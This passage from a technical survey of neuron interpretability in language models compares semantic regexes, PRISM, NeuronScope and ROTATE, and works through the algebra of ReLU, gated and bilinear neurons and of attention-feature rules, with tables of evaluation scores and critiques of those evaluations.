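Like a neuron graph, a semantic regex can give each meaning its own context, but it has no NOT operator. It also doesn't record which of the matched words the unit fires on (in this example, "stop" rather than "don't").

A program can't check such a description by itself, because fields and contexts have no fixed definition. A person or a model has to judge whether a text is about rivers, for example. The notation makes the structure of a description precise, but its words can still be ambiguous. Boggust and colleagues describe a latent that fires on the names of famous musicians. Its description was `[:field musician:]`, which would lead a reader to expect it to fire on "guitarist" too.

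The notation was tested on sparse autoencoder latents, not neurons, because latents are easier to describe. The test used 100 latents per layer from GPT-2 Small and from two autoencoder sizes for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote three descriptions of each latent: prose in the style of Bills and colleagues, based on the five texts with the strongest activations; prose in the style of EleutherAI's method, based on the top 20; and a semantic regex, based on the top ten. The table gives the average scores for GPT-2.

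| Measure | Prose, 5 texts | Prose, 20 texts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

To test clarity, GPT-4o-mini writes new texts that fit the description, and the score measures how reliably they activate the latent more than random texts do. To test responsiveness and purity, it rates how well real texts fit the description, and the scores measure how well its ratings separate activating texts from random ones. Faithfulness measures whether text generated by the model being explained fits the description better when the researchers strengthen the latent than when they remove it.

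Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose. In their statistical test, they counted the regexes as equal to prose if they scored less than five percentage points lower. By this standard, the regexes matched prose on clarity in all three sets of latents, on detection for GPT-2, and on responsiveness for the larger Gemma autoencoder. On the remaining measures, the prose based on 20 texts did better. The largest gaps were 0.15 in faithfulness for GPT-2 and 0.19 in purity for the smaller Gemma autoencoder. Semantic regexes therefore look competitive with the older prose method and somewhat less accurate than the newer one. The notation may not be the only cause, since the explainer saw half as many texts for the regexes. Boggust and colleagues also observed that the models sometimes misread the notation.

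GPT-4o-mini also judged the descriptions it had written. With the larger GPT-4o in both roles, the formats compared in much the same way. But this doesn't show whether an independent judge would agree, because the same model still wrote and judged the descriptions. If a model writes "musician" to mean the names of musicians and later reads it in the same sense, the description scores well even though it would mislead a person.

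The regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the 20-text prose and 55 for the five-text prose. They were also more consistent. The researchers took five latents per layer of GPT-2 and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one five times, from different samples of its activating texts. Two descriptions of the same latent were identical 33.6% of the time for regexes, 12.2% for the five-text prose and never for the 20-text prose. Consistent descriptions make it easier to find duplicate latents, such as two Gemma latents in different layers that both fire on "Advertisement". The comparison favours short formats, though, because two long sentences can mean the same thing without being identical.

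Because the descriptions have countable parts, Boggust and colleagues could compare layers, using 1,000 latents from each. Descriptions in later layers had more parts, and fewer consisted of a single element. Lexemes became rarer and fields more common. This fits Foote and colleagues' finding that neurons in later layers depend on more context. However, a long description can also mean that the explainer found no clear pattern. For latents that mix many concepts, GPT-4o-mini sometimes produced an incoherent list, such as "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. If that happens more often in later layers, it would account for some of the increase in parts.

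In a user study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' organisation read descriptions of GPT-2 latents. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Regexes scored at least as high as the prose descriptions based on 20 texts for 9 of the 12 latents. About six people saw each description. If the two formats were equally good, the regexes would still win at least nine of twelve comparisons about 7% of the time.

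One latent fires on times followed by "p.m.". The prose description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", which one participant took to mean any time in the evening, while everyone who saw the regex included "p.m.". For a latent that fires on days of the week within sentences, the regex was only `[:field days of the week:]`, and many people wrote just "Monday", which activated the latent weakly. The study used only latents for which both descriptions were accurate, so it measures how well people understand an accurate description.

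Alternation can describe a latent with two clear meanings, such as clothing and the name Ernest, but Boggust and colleagues don't claim to have solved polysemanticity. The explainer is given only the ten texts that activate the latent most strongly, so it can't describe a meaning that is absent from them.

### PRISM

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) groups the activating texts before the language model describes them. For each neuron or latent, the method averages the activation within each 512-token excerpt in a large collection of web text. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these averages, so that the sample includes more than the very strongest. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its content, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster,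 with the most active tokens marked, and writes one description per cluster.

PRISM averages a neuron's activation over each whole excerpt, so it favours behaviour that extends over long stretches of text and may miss a strong response to a single word. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 511 has an average of about 0.02, while a weak activation of 0.1 on every token gives an average about five times as high.

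To measure how polysemantic a unit is, the researchers turn its five descriptions into vectors $s_1, \dots, s_5$ and average the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i\rVert\,\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

The researchers interpret a low average similarity between descriptions as polysemanticity. But for a neuron with two meanings, the average also depends on how the clusters are divided between them. Suppose that two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 if they concern the same meaning and 0.1 otherwise. If four clusters contain one meaning and a fifth contains the other, six pairs of descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.1, so the average is 0.58. If the clusters are split three and two, the average is 0.42.

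Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions with a text version of *CoSy*. Gemini wrote ten texts for each description, and they compared the unit's average activation on these texts with that on 1,000 control texts. They studied about 60 units in each model, from an early, a middle and a late layer. The table gives average AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and unit | Best of PRISM's five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier single description |
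|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The single descriptions for GPT-2 XL come from Bills and colleagues, and those for the other models come from a method that also uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column of scores, which reports whichever of five descriptions scored highest on the test. The earlier methods had only one attempt, and picking the best of five raises the score substantially. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still had an AUC of 0.65, slightly higher than the 0.64 for Bills and colleagues' labels. The real descriptions are clearly better than these random ones, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.65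 for the best of five, and 0.65 compared with 0.52 on average. However, a typical PRISM description predicts activations about as well as an ordinary single label.

For the latents, even the best of five descriptions did no better than the earlier single ones. Kopf and colleagues conclude that descriptions of neurons are more reliable than descriptions of latents, but the latents scored higher on their other measure. The best descriptions had an average MAD of 6.0 for GPT-2 Small latents and 5.3 for Gemma latents, compared with 3.0 and 1.2 for the two sets of neurons, though the scores for latents varied enormously. The AUC may also underrate descriptions of latents, because a latent can be zero on an entire text and the printed formula counts a tie between two texts as a failure.

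Gemini also wrote the test texts from its own descriptions. The scores depend on the activations of the model under study, not on Gemini's judgment, but a description could still get a high score even if other readers would misinterpret it. The test also doesn't show whether the five descriptions together cover everything the unit responds to, although that coverage is the main reason for having five.

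The similarity between descriptions showed no consistent trend across layers. It was highest for the Gemma latents. For the Llama neurons, it was often close to the similarity between descriptions of unrelated neurons. This could mean that Llama neurons are highly polysemantic, or that the descriptions are wrong, since wrong descriptions would also differ from one another. The descriptions' average AUC of 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.5, makes the second explanation a serious possibility.

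The researchers also compared the similarity scores with human judgement. One of them labelled the clusters for six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions and rated how much the meanings varied. These ratings correlated strongly with the automatic scores. Only one person did this check, and because they worked from the same clusters as Gemini, it can't show whether the clusters were right.

### NeuronScope

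In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) group the explainer's statements instead of the activating texts. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes several broad explanations, then splits them into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups conditions with similar meanings. It determines the number of groups automatically, and each group must contain at least two conditions. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a separate description of the neuron. They studied neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, choosing the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers.

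GPT-4o then revises each description in up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the method keeps the best. The score is the same simulation-based correlation that Bills and colleagues used, but with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the simulator. The table gives the range across the four layers of each model.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Correlation before revision | Correlation after revision | Gain |
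|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.10 |

Revision helped in every layer, but the baseline is the same method without revision. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with an existing single-description method only by showing unscored descriptions of five Llama neurons side by side. The results therefore support revising a description, but don't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one. The formula scores each description separately, so it doesn't measure how well a neuron's descriptions perform as a set.

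The explainer and the simulator are different models here, so GPT-4o doesn't score its own descriptions. But the method keeps the highest-scoring of up to 40 candidates, which fits the descriptions to this simulator and to the texts it uses. Liu and colleagues call those texts held-out, but they guide the revision, so they can't also serve as an independent test of its result. One revised description looks more like a summary of one text than a general rule. According to the existing method, neuron 12241 in layer 10 of Llama responds to words such as "series", "combo" and "succession". One of NeuronScope's descriptions limits "combo" to the pairing of "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game.

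The final descriptions can also omit a meaning that appeared in the initial explanations. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one of GPT-4o's three initial explanations was entirely about calculation and the other two were about code, but all six final descriptions are about code. Two of them, the "#" that begins a Python comment and the first character of a comment line, often refer to the same token. The number of descriptions therefore depends on how GPT-4o words its explanations and how the algorithm groups them, as well as on what the neuron responds to.

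### Counting a neuron's meanings

Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama shows how the same behaviour can count as one meaning or three. The existing method described it as responding to the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university or state. That is one meaning. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions:

- the token "Rolla"
- cities or towns linked to notable institutions or events
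- any town, city or other populated place in the world

Rolla, a university town in Missouri, fits all three descriptions, and every city that fits the second also fits the third. Joining them with OR gives "any populated place", which is a single meaning. In the terms of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the neuron would be faceted rather than polysemantic.

A clustering algorithm could give either answer, depending on its settings. Suppose the second and third descriptions are 0.2 apart, the first and second are 0.3 apart, and the first and third are 0.5 apart. The algorithm starts by merging the second and third, whose average distance from the first, "Rolla", is 0.4. If it merges groups up to a distance of 0.5, the neuron has one meaning. With a limit of 0.3 it has two, and with a limit of 0.1 it has three.

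The descriptions make different predictions, which an experiment could test. If the neuron fires on Corvallis but not on Naples, the third description is wrong. If it fires on both, the existing method's description is too narrow. The experiment would show which names activate the neuron, but someone would still have to decide whether college towns and other towns are separate meanings.

#### The activations sampled

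A meaning can be counted only if it appears in the sample. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, which clusters texts by what the neuron's input weights pick up, describes a GPT-2 Small neuron whose common behaviour appears almost 50 times as often as a rare one. At that ratio, a random sample of ten activating texts would miss the rare behaviour about 82% of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it about 14% of the time. The paper therefore uses up to 100 texts that activate the neuron to at least 75% of its maximum.

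Including still weaker activations usually raises the number of meanings found. La Rosa and colleagues, who used the full range of activations, judged far more image units to be polysemantic than Mu and Andreas, who used the strongest. But some of the extra meanings may not be real. Kopf and colleagues described GPT-2 XL neurons using the texts in the lowest quarter of average activation. These descriptions had an average AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.52 for descriptions of other neurons. Such descriptions would make a neuron look more polysemantic without predicting when it fires.

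The choice of texts matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a unit in the final layer of BERT, an earlier transformer. The sentences that activated it most in a dataset of Quora questions seemed to be about song titles, but the top examples from Wikipedia had nothing to do with them. Someone who used only one of these datasets could have found a single convincing meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

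Even small changes in the sample can matter. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) ranked the channels of an image classifier, ResNet-50, by how polysemantic they were, using each channel's 50 most activating image patches. Using 40 patches instead produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original.

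#### The number of clusters allowed

PRISM always produces five descriptions, however many meanings the neuron has. Its similarity score can show that several descriptions are near-duplicates, but it can't recover a sixth meaning. Other methods fix the number at two. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer et al., 2025) splits each unit's examples into two groups and measures how much the groups differ.

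Testing for polysemanticity by splitting a unit's examples into two clusters can make a unit with three meanings seem less polysemantic than a unit with two. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to image units, treating a unit as polysemantic if the split made each cluster much more uniform. For one unit that seemed to have three meanings, the split helped little because at least one cluster still contained a mixture.

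Gupta and Kumar allowed two to five clusters per channel and usually found that two or three fitted best. Because the minimum was two, the method divides every channel, even one that responds only to dog faces, and uses other scores to identify weak divisions. To check whether the clusters were tighter than chance, Gupta and Kumar compared them with clusters found in randomly rotated data. But rotation preserves the distances between points, so the rotated data should cluster just as well as the original. They also found that replacing a channel's strongest patch with one from its other cluster significantly lowered the activation, which raises further doubt because a channel with two real meanings should respond to both.

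Even an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, such as HDBSCAN, needs a rule for when to separate two groups. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* merges clusters up to a distance of 0.5, which gives six clusters for one neuron in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Two of the six concern numbers of events, and a slightly higher limit might have merged them. The paper includes the full hierarchy of merges so that readers can see which clusters are related.

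#### The measure of similarity

PRISM groups texts by their general content, so if a neuron fires on "stop" after "don't" in articles about football, cooking and law, PRISM could put the articles in three clusters. A method that compares what the neuron's input weights pick up should group them together, because the neuron responds to the same phrase in each.

The measure affects the result even when the texts stay the same. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* found a typical distance of 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them using its weighted vectors, and 0.31 and 0.63 using the plain vectors that enter the feed-forward block. The weighted vectors separate the clusters more clearly, but a limit of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for both kinds of vector.

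When a measure relies on another model, its results depend partly on how that model distinguishes meanings. Gupta and Kumar scored 200 image channels on whether each cluster had a clear name, using two versions of CLIP's text encoder. The two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.21, and a channel that seemed to have distinct meanings under one encoder often did not under the other.

Some units may have no correct number of meanings. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), which studied an image model, suggests that it may be more useful to treat some concepts as varying continuously. A neuron might respond most strongly to small university towns, less to other American towns and least to foreign capitals, with no clear boundary between them. One could then describe how strongly it responds to each kind of place without deciding how many meanings it has.

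## How a neuron combines features, from theory and from trained weights

Formulas, neuron graphs and written descriptions all begin with a record of what made a neuron fire. Researchers can also study the neuron's weights, which determine its response to every combination of features, including those that never appear in a sample of text. The algebra is short for a neuron with two or three inputs, but in a trained model researchers also have the much harder task of finding out which features the weights pick up.

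### Thresholds that act as AND and OR

Suppose that a neuron picks up two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. For example, $x_1$ could mean that the current token is "stop", and $x_2$ that the previous token is "don't". (An attention block must already have copied the information about "don't" into the current token's vector.) With weights of 1, a bias of −1 and a ReLU, the activation is

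$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The weighted sum plus bias is −1 with neither feature, 0 with one and 1 with both. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the neuron fires only when both features are present and therefore computes the AND of the two features.

A weaker negative bias gives a response more like OR. With a bias of −0.5, the activation is 0 with neither feature, 0.5 with one and 1.5 with both. The neuron fires whenever at least one feature is present, but three times as strongly when both are. A formula explanation records only whether the neuron fires, so it would describe this neuron as a plain OR. A negative weight gives AND NOT, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is positive only when the first feature is present without the second.

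XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is present, needs more than one such neuron. The sum for both features equals the sum for the first alone, plus the sum for the second alone, minus the sum for neither. So if the sum is above the firing threshold for each feature alone but not for neither, it must also be above the threshold for both. Two neurons are enough, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 with exactly one feature and 0 otherwise.

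A similar argument shows that a plain neuron cannot respond to two words only in their respective contexts if each word involved is a separate feature. Suppose the neuron fires on "stop" after "don't" and on "bank" near "river". The sums for these two combinations have the same total as the sums for the swapped ones, "bank" after "don't" and "stop" near "river", so the neuron must also fire on at least one of the swapped combinations. A neuron graph with only the two original paths would wrongly predict that it fires on neither. The neuron can avoid this only if an earlier layer has already combined "don't" and "stop" into a single feature.

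Real features also vary in strength, and one strong feature can activate the AND neuron without the other. For example, the neuron has an activation of 1 when $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 0. The explanation "A AND B" may therefore be right for typical inputs but wrong when A is unusually strong.

### Measuring an interaction

The interaction between two features is the part of the response to both that is not the sum of the responses to each alone:

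$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The last term adds back the neuron's response when neither feature is present, because both subtracted responses include it. For the AND neuron, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

| Neuron | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
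| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The sign of an interaction can depend on what one measures. If one records only whether the second neuron fires, its responses become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the interaction changes from 0.5 to −1. For three features, the interaction is how much the third feature changes the interaction between the first two.

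For a ReLU neuron, the interaction between two features also depends on which other features are present. Adding a third feature with a weight of 1 to the AND neuron's input cancels the bias. The activation becomes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and the interaction falls from 1 to 0. The same two features can therefore interact in one sentence and not in another, so no fixed table of pairwise interactions can describe the neuron.

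### Neurons that multiply two sums

A fixed table does exist for a bilinear neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums and applies no other nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its activation as

$$(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^T (\mathbf{w}\mathbf{v}^T)\, \mathbf{x} = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j$$

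The matrix $\mathbf{w}\mathbf{v}^T$ is a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. For example, weights of $\mathbf{w} = (2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (1, -1)$ give

$$\mathbf{w}\mathbf{v}^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries, 2 and −1, are the responses to each input alone. The off-diagonal entries add up to −1, which is the interaction. The formula also gives −1, since the activation is 0 with both inputs, 2 with only the first, −1 with only the second and 0 with neither. This interaction stays the same whatever other features are present, so a bilinear neuron has no three-way interactions. If features are directions in $\mathbf{x}$ rather than single entries, the same calculation works with the dot products of each direction with $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$.

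Multiplication also removes the limits on a plain neuron. With $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{v} = (1, -1)$, the activation is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is XOR. One neuron can also represent the two meanings with separate contexts. If "don't" and "stop" have weights of 1 in both sums, and "river" and "bank" have weights of −1, the activation is 4 for each correct pair, 1 for any word alone and 0 for the swapped pairs.

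The gated neurons of most current language models are nearly bilinear when the gate is open. The activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ and $u = \mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the SiLU, $\sigma(g) = g/(1 + e^{-g})$, which is 3.93 at $g = 4$ but only −0.07 at $g = -4$. For clearly positive $g$, the activation is therefore close to the product $gu$, which can be rewritten as

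$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}$$

The sum $g + u$ is the dot product of the input with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$, so inputs along that direction raise the activation, while inputs along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ lower it. With $g = 4$, the activation is about 15.7 if $u$ is 4 and about −15.7 if $u$ is −4. With $g = -4$, the gate is almost closed, and the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.3 for either value of $u$.

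Each sign of the activation thus has its own preferred input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found this for strongly active neurons, and they treat each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, when comparing neurons with trained replacements for a feed-forward block. (They write the second direction as $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$, which is the same line, but inputs must point the other way to keep the gate open.) They also report that the two directions are nearly orthogonal, which would follow if $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ had similar lengths, since the dot product of the two directions is the difference between the squared lengths. The directions can therefore respond to unrelated features, so a single label for a gated neuron may describe only half of what it does.

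### Interactions in bilinear language models

Pearce and colleagues trained transformers with bilinear feed-forward blocks so that they could read interactions from the weights. The bilinear models predicted text as well as gated ones when trained for the same amount of time, but slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

They did not explain neurons one at a time. They chose an output direction, such as the one that activates a particular sparse autoencoder latent, and added up the tables of all the neurons, weighting each by how much the neuron contributes to that direction. They then split the combined table $Q$ into eigenvectors $\mathbf{e}_i$, which are orthogonal directions, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

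$$\mathbf{x}^T Q\, \mathbf{x} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$$

Each term depends on only one direction, so no interactions remain between them. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, their directions explain most of the output.

The main language example is a latent in a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The latent fires on negations such as "not" and "never", and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Most of the latents with the strongest interactions in its table either respond to negation or make negative words such as "bad" more likely. Latents from these two groups interact strongly with each other, but each has almost no effect alone. The weights therefore implement an AND of the two groups, which turns an expected "bad" into an expected "good" after "not".

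The two largest eigenvalues in magnitude, 0.62 and −0.66, work like the two squares in the formula for $gu$. A sentiment latent alone activates both directions equally, so their contributions nearly cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive direction becomes much more active than the negative one. A prediction from these two directions correlated at 0.66 with the output latent's activation, or 0.76 on tokens where that latent was active. Pearce and colleagues say they hand-picked this example.

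They also tested many latents in the TinyStories model and in two larger models, with 12 and 16 layers, trained on web text. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a latent's activation, and two were enough for most latents to exceed 0.75. But these correlations cover only tokens on which the latent was active, so they are little help in judging precision, which also depends on how often the approximation would predict firing on other tokens. The result also depends on the autoencoder, because training it for longer drastically improved the approximations but barely changed its other scores.

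Pearce and colleagues trained a small bilinear network on an image task where the right answer was known. The network classified whether a picture resembled either one particular handwritten "1" or its photographic negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target. Because the formula squares the match between the picture and the eigenvector, the same direction responds to both the "1" and its negative. Someone who looked only at the active pictures might have concluded that this single rule was two separate meanings.

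### Splitting a neuron's weights into vocabulary channels

Few language models are bilinear, so a method for existing models has to work with ordinary gated neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits each of a neuron's weight vectors into several directions. Each direction, called a vocabulary channel, corresponds to a small group of tokens.

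The method compares a weight vector with the model's vocabulary. Multiplying the vector $\mathbf{w}$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which the model uses to turn its final vectors into token scores, gives a score for every token. If the vector represents one clear concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should have scores near the average. Kurtosis measures this:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z - \mu}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

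Here $z$ is a token's score, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. The kurtosis would be about 5 if one token in ten scored 1 and the others scored 0, and about 995 if only one in a thousand scored 1. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

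To find a channel $\mathbf{v}$, ROTATE starts from a random reflection of $\mathbf{w}$ and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}U)\big) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w})$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises directions far from the original weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. Without the masking, it would keep finding the same channel.

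The researchers ran 50 rounds per weight vector instead of estimating how many meanings a neuron has, so the number of channels, like PRISM's five descriptions, is not a count of meanings. But the channels are reproducible. When the researchers repeated the search from different starting points for 50 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 and shared most of their top tokens.

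#### One neuron with two functions

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows how the channels relate to the two signs of a gated neuron. It activates positively on technical text about negation or plus and minus signs, such as a statement that $x - y$ equals $x + (-y)$, and negatively on text about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817".

One of the gate's channels contains forms of "negative", and another contains forms of "until". The other input vector, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$, has similar channels. Text about delay opens the gate but makes the second sum negative, so the activation is negative. Text about polarity makes both sums positive.

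The output weights have channels too. A positive activation makes words such as "positive" and "negative" more likely, and a negative activation promotes words such as "wasn't", "until" and "wait". A description based only on positive activations would miss the second function.

#### Tests of the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the gate channels of 100 random neurons in each of four layers. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, 40 sentences that fitted it and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. In a second test, they took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched each text. A judge model then tried to pick that channel's description from five, four of which came from other neurons. The baseline used the sparse autoencoder latents whose directions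 were most similar to the neuron's weights.

| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Latents that passed | Random baseline | Texts matched, channels | Texts matched, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

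The table shows the better of two versions of the latent baseline. Guessing would match 0.20 of the texts. The channels did better in every layer, but more than half of those in Gemma failed the first test. The random baseline also passed far more often than the 5% expected if the two sets of sentences activated the neuron equally, so some channels may have passed because of general differences between the sets.

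The researchers also removed one channel at a time from the gate's weights. Removing the channel that a text's vector pointed along most strongly brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Choosing the channel this way explains part of the contrast, but it doesn't guarantee that the activation would nearly vanish or that the other channels would have so little effect.

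The tests matter because the channels contain tokens that one wouldn't find by looking at the original weights. In a sample of Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own list of scores. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE does more than reorder the neuron's top tokens. But randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle, so only the tests on activations can show that the channels belong to the neuron.

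#### Comparison with descriptions based on activations

The researchers then combined the channel descriptions into one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. For 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, they compared these with two kinds of descriptions based on activations. The first came from an existing method that generates several candidates from strongly activating texts and selects one by simulation. The second was based on the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, along with the top tokens of the neuron's weights. A judge model received a text on which the neuron was active and chose the description that better explained the activation. It judged each pair in both orders, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times.

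The channel descriptions won most comparisons. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, they beat the existing method 63–69% of the time. On the 100 strongest texts, they nearly tied with the second kind of description, which is unsurprising because that kind relies on them. The weights don't change with how strongly the neuron fires, so they may cover moderate activations better.

However, the judge saw only texts on which the neuron was active, so it could not penalize a broad description for also matching texts on which the neuron was inactive. For one neuron in layer 12, the winning description covered the word "the" and ten themes, including workplace interactions, code overrides, authentication and female names. It beat "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation" on a sentence about a cruise ship's dining room, in which the neuron fired on "the". The winning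 description may have better recall, but its precision could be very low. A fair comparison would use both descriptions to predict activations on ordinary text.

ROTATE finds the channels from weights alone, but the language model that describes them also receives up to five activating text examples for each. Because channels consist of tokens, the method can't describe features that have no clear link to the vocabulary, such as a token's position in the text.

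### Rules for attention features

A neuron's weights can combine "stop" with "the previous token was *don't*" only after an attention block has moved the information about "don't" to the position of "stop". Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in this attention step in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, where a head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. Their rules therefore describe latents of attention outputs, not neurons.

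At each token $t$, an attention head looks back over the text and calculates a score $s_{t,i}$ for every token $i$ up to and including $t$. It converts the scores into weights $a_{t,i}$ that add up to 1. If $c_i$ is the amount by which the content of token $i$ promotes a latent, the latent's activation is approximately

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, c_i\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

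The researchers looked for three kinds of rules:

- A skip-gram rule makes the latent fire when one token follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
- An absence rule stops the latent from firing when a certain token is present.
- A counting rule makes the activation depend on how often a word has occurred. One latent in the first layer responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

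One latent in the first layer fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The token "twitter" has little direct effect on the latent, but it lowers the activation by drawing attention away from "://". As a simplified example, suppose "://" has an attention score of 2 and promotes the latent by 1. If no other token gets any attention, the activation is 1. Adding "twitter" with a score of 3 and no direct effect lowers it to $e^2/(e^2 + e^3)$, or 0.27, and a second "twitter" lowers it to 0.16.

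#### Precision and recall as rules are added

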